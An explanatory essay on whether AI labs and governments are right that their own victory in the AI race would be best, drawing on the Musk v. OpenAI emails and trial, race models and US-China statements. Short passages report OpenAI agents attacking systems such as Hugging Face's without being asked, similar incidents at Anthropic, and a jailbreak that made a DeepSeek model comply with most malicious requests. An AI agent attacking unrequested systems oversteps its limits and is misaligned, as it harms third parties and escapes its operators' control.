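# The belief that one's own side would be the better winner of the AI race

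## What the claim "better that we win" means

Companies and governments that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence often justify the effort by saying that the world would be better off if they got there first. An American laboratory may believe this about itself and a rival laboratory, and officials in Washington may believe it about the United States and China. People use this belief to defend moving fast with a technology that many of them call dangerous. They reason that someone will build it anyway, so it had better be them. How good that reasoning is depends on what "better" means, how much better the outcome would be, and who is judging.

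### The competitors and the prize

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), a commentary in Fortune, describes the contest to build the most capable models in the United States as largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of serious developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Others are DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan, a food-delivery company that released a strong model in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. Gul says these companies compete as ferociously with one another as with anyone abroad.

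The American lead over China is small and unsteady. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that American developers built every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to about the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on another index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

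Both governments take part. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Chinese leaders call for faster development and technological self-reliance, but also for controls on the risks. Whether China is racing toward the same goal is uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, before the Americans do. They add that Washington, which has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, does not appear to be racing consistently either.

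Being first might matter a great deal because AI can help to build better AI. Engineers already use AI systems to write much of the code for the next generation. If that help keeps growing, each generation could arrive faster than the last, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months might widen until nobody could close it. Some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues survey think the first state or group to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes a milder claim. It argues that a country with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner, which turns an advantage in chips into a lasting advantage in AI. The company expects that the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears will then shape the rules and norms for everyone.

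These expectations may be wrong. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead. Anthropic cautions that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. A winner is the company or country that reaches the most capable AI first *and* gains lasting influence from it, so there may never be one. If others catch up within months and nobody's influence lasts, it matters much less who came first.

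### Three claims in one word

Someone who says "it would be better if we won" may mean only that winning would be better for their own side, for example by increasing the company's revenue or the country's security. Rivals can all be right about this. An American general who thinks the United States would be safer with the best AI does not contradict a Chinese general who thinks China would be safer with it. President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is a claim of this kind about any winner, and it does not imply that any particular side's victory would be good for the rest of the world.

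Rivals can also all be wrong that winning would be good for them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher who studies the future of AI, compares them to cities that drag wooden horses through their gates for fear that an enemy city will get one first, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She points out that the fact that people are racing doesn't show that it serves their interests. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes the same possibility in an economic model, where firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. Once the market is large enough, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

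A different claim is that victory would be better by our values. Rivals can disagree about this without either getting a fact wrong. Anthropic wants democratically elected governments to shape the norms for AI, and counts censorship among the dangers of leadership by the Chinese Communist Party. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political, institutional and ideological security. If both expected that worldwide dominance by American models would make it harder for the Party to control political discussion in China, Anthropic could take that as a reason to hope for an American victory and Chen as a reason to fear one. Someone who believes in universal moral truths may still say that one of them is mistaken, but testing an AI system would not show which.

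In practice, arguments about values usually include predictions that can be false, such as that a Chinese lead would spread automated repression abroad, or that an American lead would stay in the hands of elected governments. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators at home.

The claim can also mean that one side's victory would be better by a standard its rivals share. The clearest candidate is avoiding a catastrophe that kills everyone, which no competitor wants. In 2023 many leading researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rivals who each claim to be the better winner by this standard cannot all be right, because the answer does not depend on who is speaking. Suppose the head of Laboratory A says that such a catastrophe is less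 likely if A gets there first, while the head of Laboratory B says that it is less likely if B does. At least one of them is mistaken, and both are if the risks are equal. If ten laboratories each held that they were the safest possible winner, at least nine would be wrong, even if each had reasoned sensibly from what its staff knew.

Even extinction is an incomplete standard, since people who agree that it would be terrible can disagree about what else is as bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, much as the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" treated defeat as worse than nuclear war. Two governments could therefore accept the same estimate of the danger and still choose differently.

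The distinction matters most to people outside the contest. They have no reason to care that a victory would enrich somebody else's company, and they may not share the winner's values. The claim gives them a reason to prefer one competitor only if it rests on a standard they also hold.

### The value gap and the cost of getting it wrong

Even if a competitor is right that its own victory would be better, it still has to ask how much better. The value gap is someone's estimate of how much better the outcome would be if one side won rather than its rival. When the standard is avoiding catastrophe, the gap is the chance of catastrophe if the rival wins minus the chance if that side wins.

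Suppose a company's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if their company builds the technology first and at 30% if another company does, a value gap of 15 percentage points. The company has a 40% chance of winning at a cautious pace and a 50% chance if it races. All the probabilities here are illustrative. At the cautious pace, the overall risk is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30%, or 24%. If the company races, the risk is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 30%, or 22.5%. Racing removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the value gap (0.10 × 15).

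Racing also adds risk. Rendall and colleagues expect it to leave less time to make AI pursue the goals people intend, draw money away from safety research, and encourage secrecy. Everyone faces the added risk whoever wins, but racing changes the winner in only one case in ten. With these numbers, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1.5 points of risk.

If racing adds 1 point of risk, the leaders still expect the total risk to fall from 24% to 23.5%, so they believe racing is justified. But if they have overrated the difference between themselves and their rival, and the true gap is 5 points, racing removes only half a point of risk while still adding 1. The same decision is then harmful, because it raises the total risk by half a point.

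| True value gap (points) | Risk that racing removes (points) | Net change in risk if racing adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 lower |
| 10 | 1.0 | none |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 higher |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 higher |

The break-even gap, here 10 points, is the added risk divided by the extra chance of winning. A competitor whose true advantage is 8 points would be a much safer winner, as it believes, but should not race. People who argue about whether one company is more responsible than another often miss this because they assume that being safer is enough to justify racing.

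The example also assumes that the rival doesn't react, but real rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a competitor who refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, and that a country convinced that a race is inevitable may bring one about. If the rival in the example speeds up in response, and the company's chance of winning rises by 5 points instead of 10, then even the full 15-point gap removes only 0.75 points of risk, which is less than the 1 point that racing adds.

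The benefit of racing also depends on which rival the company would displace. An American laboratory may justify its speed by pointing to China while taking most of its extra chance of winning from other American laboratories. Suppose it believes that its own victory would carry 25 points less risk than a Chinese developer's and 3 points less than an American competitor's. Suppose also that racing raises its chance of winning by ten points, nine taken from American competitors and one from the Chinese developer. Racing then reduces risk by 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 25 points, or 0.52. The gap with the Chinese developer accounts for less than half of that small reduction.

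Some considerations favour the racer. A company at the frontier can do safety research on the most capable models, press governments for rules, and adopt precautions that its competitors feel obliged to copy. A competitor with a comfortable lead can also use part of it for safety work. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made that case for the United States in 2024, and Anthropic likewise warns that a close contest would push companies to release models without prudent testing. Rendall and colleagues agree that close competition is dangerous but argue against seeking a large lead, since a country that tries to pull far ahead may provoke the race it hopes to escape. The two sides disagree about whether a determined rival can be left behind, and a larger value gap does not make that easier.

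A belief in a large gap can also make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this effect in an early mathematical model of AI competition. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

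Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and capability varies over the same range as safety. With enmity at 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With enmity at 0.75, it is about 33%. With enmity at 0.5, both teams take full precautions and the chance is zero. The model is very simple and the exact figures depend on its assumptions, but lowering enmity lowers the risk in every version they examine.

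In the case just described, the teams choose identical levels of safety, so neither is the safer winner, but at high enmity each would take a large risk to stop the other. A team can therefore strongly prefer its own victory even when neither side would be the better winner by the shared standard. Because the teams act on the enmity they feel, a mistaken belief about how bad a rival's success would be leads to the same cuts in safety as a correct one.

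The size of the value gap determines whether racing helps, and what competitors believe about its size affects how dangerous the race becomes. Nobody can check an estimate of the gap by waiting, because it compares a world in which one side wins with a world in which the other does, and at most one of them will exist. Most of the people who make the estimate also hope to win. A self-serving belief, meaning one that favours its holder and is held more firmly than the evidence warrants, would inflate the estimate on which the decision to race depends. How far can a competitor trust its own estimate, and how far can anyone else trust it?

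## What rival AI companies say about themselves and each other

Four of the companies now in the AI race exist largely because their founders distrusted someone already in it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and their colleagues set up OpenAI in 2015 so that Google would not be the first to build advanced AI. Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, founded xAI in 2023, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in 2026, made public many of the founders' private messages, which outsiders can now compare with the companies' public statements.

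### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, run through a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

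A month later Altman gave more details of the plan. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". As an alternative to control by Google, a foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to everything.

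Google bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's London laboratory, in 2014. Musk traced his distrust to a 2015 conversation with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony that Page predicted a utopia, dismissed his worries about the risks and called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult. In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence in that message that DeepMind held such a philosophy. According to AI Directory's summary of The Verge's trial coverage, Brockman later testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and once asked over dinner whether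 Hassabis was evil.

OpenAI's founders distrusted the other side and were equally sure of their own. On the day OpenAI announced its founding, Musk told its staff that larger organisations outgunned them but that "we have right on our side and that counts for a lot".

Openness was supposed to set OpenAI apart from Google, but the founders soon agreed among themselves that it would be temporary. Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever partly agreed, reasoning that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".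 The founders did not entirely hide this. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a fact-checker at Wired that giving away research might not always be the best approach.

### The warning about an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars, more than they expected a nonprofit to raise, and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. OpenAI published many of their emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose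 to.

Musk had described his intentions differently a week earlier, writing that his initial control would "change quickly", that he would have about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen, and that he should probably lose if all the other members opposed him. Sutskever and Brockman doubted that he would still feel that way once AGI was near. The deal collapsed, so neither view was tested.

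The two also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their own decisions. Brockman had written in his journal the previous month that one outcome would take him to a billion dollars, according to *Live updates*, daily reports from the trial by the Bay Area television station KTVU. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

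In January 2018 Musk told colleagues that OpenAI was heading for certain failure against Google. Brockman replied that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he wanted OpenAI to try to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, appealing to a standard that every competitor shares.

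He also believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. That prediction about the company's own merit failed. In September 2026, more than eight years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his essay.

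Musk resigned in February 2018. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that at the farewell meeting Musk seemed to want to build AGI very fast because he feared what somebody else would do with it. Achiam told him this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. According to Brockman, Musk said he would not work on safety in his new project because catching up mattered most, and that there was no purpose in the "sheep" dictating safety if the "wolves" did not.

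If these accounts are accurate, Musk used his low opinion of a rival as a reason to take less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled this effect five years earlier as enmity. However, both witnesses had an interest in the case. Brockman was a defendant, and Achiam said he holds a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million.

### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

After the quarrel, Achiam's colleagues gave him a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". It came from Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI with six others to found Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) describes the company's explicit goal as creating safe AI. Fewer of its founders' private messages are public, so the reasons for the split are less clear than those for Musk's departure. The founders evidently thought they could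 do the work better outside OpenAI than under its leadership.

In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, Altman wrote to Musk that he was grateful for Musk's help and that Musk's public attacks hurt. Musk apologised for any hurt, but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Fortune (2026) reprinted the exchange from the pre-trial documents. Musk returned to the race in March 2023 by starting xAI, according to OpenAI's timeline. He complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, and promised an AI that would seek the truth.

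Sutskever has been through several of these breaks. He left Google to join OpenAI, and two years later he warned Musk about dictatorship. In November 2023, according to Musk's lawyer at the trial, he told OpenAI's board that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying. Altman disputed the lawyer's account. The board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, and Sutskever left the following spring. His next company, Safe Superintelligence, promised to make safe superintelligence its only product and to keep commercial pressure away from the work.

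This distrust is more than rivalry, because Musk, Sutskever and Amodei had worked with the people they left and knew things about them that outsiders did not. But they left during disputes about control, money or strategy, which make it harder to judge former colleagues fairly. Even if they judged fairly, evidence that Google would be a dangerous winner would not show that OpenAI would be a safe one, and Altman's failings, whatever they are, would not show how Musk would use the same power. Each founder who started a company because of this argument also added a competitor to the race.

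### Trust on trial

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission he had funded, and Microsoft of helping them. The trial ran in Oakland, California, from late April to 18 May 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes the central fight as being over whether either man would put safety ahead of money and control. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original mission. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. He recalled that when they asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children.

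Cross-examination went badly for both men. Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with former colleagues and directors who had called him dishonest. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that Altman told the court he believed he was trustworthy but, when asked whether he had always told the truth, replied that there were surely times when he had not. Musk had to explain why he objected to a for-profit OpenAI but had started a for-profit rival. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, he said yes, and he agreed that this applied to xAI. That admission deserves more weight than most of the testimony because it went against his own interest.

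OpenAI's evidence of its care came from Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on its board, who testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety and that he had not seen it put profit first. Outsiders could in principle check the headcount, but it does not show how often the safety staff prevail when they disagree with the people selling the product.

After less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk announced an appeal and maintained that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only question was when (The Decoder, 2026). A ruling on the merits would have decided whether OpenAI broke its obligations to a donor, but not whether OpenAI or xAI would make the better race winner.

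The private emails made public through the trial are good evidence that the founders sincerely feared their rivals, because people have less reason to pose when writing to colleagues than when writing press releases. The emails are not evidence that the fears were correct, and the parties to the lawsuit chose many of the messages the public has seen.

### What the companies claim now

Anthropic makes the most elaborate case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is a "race to the top", in which it tries to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that competitors start to compete on safety too. He writes that the company has tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit.

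Under this argument, Anthropic does not have to win the race, only stay close enough to the front that customers and rivals take notice. The strategy succeeds if rivals copy its precautions. But a careful company that keeps pace with the leaders also gives them one more reason to hurry, and that harm is hard to measure. Amodei himself now thinks that investing in safety is not enough and that the whole industry must slow down.

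OpenAI puts more emphasis on access. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), the company describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and points to a free version of its tools that hundreds of millions of people use. It also repeats the principle that no individual should have absolute control over OpenAI.

Google DeepMind, which the other labs set out to beat, says it wants to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity, and it points to its scientific record. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

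Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, titled his August 2026 letter on AI "The future is for everyone". A year earlier he had contrasted Meta, which he said wanted to give each person a superintelligence to use for their own goals, with companies that would direct it centrally towards automating work. Musk's argument for xAI is that a system built to seek the truth about the universe would find humans interesting and would therefore be unlikely to wipe them out. This is a weak guarantee, since an AI could be interested in people without caring how they fare.

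| Argument | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| *Shared:* AI is coming anyway | Altman in 2015; Amodei in 2026, with authoritarian powers as the alternative builder |
| *Shared:* a rival would be worse | Musk on DeepMind, then on OpenAI; Sutskever and Brockman on Musk; Zuckerberg on centralised AI |
| *Shared:* we are careful | Amodei on caution before speed; Kolter on OpenAI's safety staff; Google DeepMind's mission |
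| *Differs:* safety research | Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence |
| *Differs:* wide access | OpenAI, Meta |
| *Differs:* openness | OpenAI at its founding; Meta with its Llama models |
| *Differs:* truth-seeking | xAI |
| *Differs:* scientific benefit | Google DeepMind |

Several of the distinctive claims could be true together. Anthropic might do the best safety research while OpenAI reaches the most people. But the companies disagree about which danger matters most. Someone who mainly fears that a few people will control AI has reason to prefer openness and wide access, while someone who mainly fears that AI will escape control or help a terrorist has reason to prefer a developer that restricts its most capable models. Sutskever saw this conflict in 2016, and it is still one reason sincere people can rank the same companies differently.

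A company acting out of self-interest can also give any of these reasons. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small open model soon, before a competitor did. He listed as one advantage that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the email, a trial exhibit that he dates to 1 October, on his website (Willison 2026). At the trial, OpenAI argued in its defence that it had dropped its commitment to open source so as not to speed up competitors. The company thus had competitive reasons both to publish and to keep things secret, and an observer who saw only the decision could not tell which reason lay behind it.

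The leaders make similar accusations about one another. In November 2026 Amodei responded to a report about AI and free will by accusing rival chief executives of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He argued that AI must answer to democracy, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed (Constantin 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

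### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on the company's claim to be different. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". It says Anthropic uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". The center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, said the signatories were united by alarm at any company that persuades itself that its own dominance would serve the world best.

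The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. They agree on little else. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that building superintelligence now would probably kill everyone, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 names by the next evening, and the organisers reported more than 1,000 by 24 November.

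Some of the critics have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which named Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched. Those ties are a reason to check the charges, and anyone can do so for at least two. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's rivals face the lobbying charge too. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

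The organisers say they single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is an exaggeration, since Brockman wanted the moral high ground for OpenAI in 2018 and Safe Superintelligence put safety in its name. More importantly, the signatories do not say that any competitor would be a better winner. Someone could sign while believing that Anthropic is the most careful company in the industry but still far too dangerous.

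Anthropic had answered similar criticism two months earlier, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. The critics, however, question whether Anthropic is safe at all, and it could have stronger safeguards than its rivals and still be unsafe.

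### Doubts from inside

Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to PBS (2026). His testimony is harder to attribute to loyalty because he had worked at both and was leaving. It is still one person's view, and he offered it as a reason to distrust both companies, not to rank them.

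His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of it. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He later explained that he was worried about future systems and considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Anthropic had acknowledged in 2023 that its research might fail. Another of its safety researchers, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February 2026, saying that his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

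Amodei has also acknowledged problems at his own company. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Rather than use the incident to show that a rival was careless, he wrote that similar, though less severe, incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

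None of these people has said that a rival would be the better winner. Hubinger can consistently think that Anthropic might fail disastrously and that other companies are more likely to. But his admission weakens the case for a large value gap. If no company yet has a plan for controlling superintelligence, the gap is a difference between two risks that nobody knows how to estimate, and good safety practices with today's models may be little evidence of the size of either. Amodei's reason for building the technology at all depends less on the failings of OpenAI or Google than on the prospect that stopping "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

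## What the United States and China say about each other's victory

Amodei mainly has China in mind when he writes about an authoritarian power, and many officials in Washington share his fear of a Chinese victory. Chinese officials reject the charge, but in public they seldom argue that the world would be better off if China won. Instead, they object to anyone winning alone. People on both sides mix claims about political values with claims about safety, which the two countries judge by the same standard.

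### The American case

Anthropic makes the case in most detail in its May 2026 paper on competition with China. It starts with how the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack companies and governments abroad. In Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live, security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. Anthropic argues that human officers alone could not repress people on that scale. It adds that China has exported such technology to autocrats elsewhere, who use it to stifle dissent.

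Dictators have always depended on police officers, censors and soldiers, who cost money and sometimes refuse to shoot at a crowd. Anthropic thinks that powerful AI could end this dependence by automating surveillance and repression. A ruler who no longer needed loyal enforcers would be much harder to overthrow, so the harm could last longer than under any past tyranny. If that is right, it could matter a great deal whether the United States or China wins. Aschenbrenner made an earlier version of this argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, warning that authoritarians could use superintelligence for world conquest and "to enforce total control internally".

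The evidence that the Party uses AI for repression is stronger than the evidence that an American victory would reduce it. The Party already polices its citizens with models that trail the American ones, so it does not need the world's best AI to do this. An American victory would help people inside China only if it gave Washington some way to change Beijing's behaviour, though it might do more for people elsewhere. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, Chinese firms sell AI to few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and the lead gives Washington leverage in negotiations. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind and cheap enough to spread through poorer countries in data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba. Both scenarios come from a company that would gain from weaker Chinese competition, which does not make them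 false. Nobody knows how much a 12-month lead would change the Chinese government's behaviour.

Anthropic makes a separate argument about safety. By its count, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It also cites the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, which lets anyone run the models and remove their safeguards.

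A Chinese official has as much reason as an American one to fear a terrorist with such a model, so this argument appeals to a shared standard. But it mostly concerns misuse by people. Neither the count of publications nor the jailbreak test measures whether a Chinese superintelligence would be more likely than an American one to escape control. Amodei asserts that it would, writing that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. His claim is hard to reconcile with his admission that agents across the industry, including at Anthropic, have attacked systems without permission. He adds that even if Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

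Altman makes the same contrast between democracies and dictatorships. In his view, as Stan (2026) describes it in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, either the United States and its allies build the technology and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments use it to cement and expand their power. Altman made this argument in a 2024 newspaper article and has since repeated it to Congress. He and Amodei agree about who should win, although Amodei takes a harder line on chip exports. Altman's two options leave out other outcomes, such as an American victory whose benefits stay with a few companies, or a world in which both countries have advanced AI and neither dominates.

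The Trump administration promises the rest of the world less, and the reasons it gives for wanting an American victory are reasons for Americans. Trump's slogan is that whoever wins AI wins, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "we are leading China, and all others". The White House's AI Action Plan makes "global dominance" the goal and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits.

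Other officials appeal to fears that foreigners might share. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave people "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In a post quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that AI safety would be most endangered if any other country "set the global standard". Taken literally, this would include the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than Washington does.

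### The Chinese case

In October 2023 China's foreign ministry issued a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. MIRI, which Soares runs, wants governments to cooperate against superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging statements. *人工智能时代的全球治理* ("Global governance in the age of AI"), from the Chinese university SCUT, summarizes the Initiative and stresses its opposition to "technological hegemony" and "digital monopoly", phrases that Chinese writers usually aim at the United States.

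The action plan that followed in July 2025 contains more practical offers. According to the English text in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, China wants to help poorer countries develop AI suited to their own conditions and to build a transnational open-source community.

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, delivered in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) said that countries should develop AI together and that it should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He called for open source and collaboration, said AI must always remain under human control, and opposed "overstretching the national security concept". He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and celebrated the launch of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. One person at the conference put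 it more bluntly to Fortune (2026): "China will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology."

The Party's press is harsher. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls, bypassing the United Nations to form exclusive clubs and forcing a single standard of values on everyone else. The essay does not name the United States, but the description fits Washington best. Qing also cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

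The disagreement is partly about political values. Qing writes that Europe and America start from the rights of the individual, while developing countries seek to balance individual and public interests and put more weight on the right to develop. Xi wants AI to preserve the diversity of civilisations. Someone in Kenya or Indonesia might well share the wish not to depend on a few American companies. But this argument assumes that everyone in a country shares the same values, so it gives a Uyghur or a Chinese dissident no reason to expect Chinese AI to respect theirs. It also suits China's interests, since openness favours a country with fewer advanced chips, much as export controls favour the country with more.

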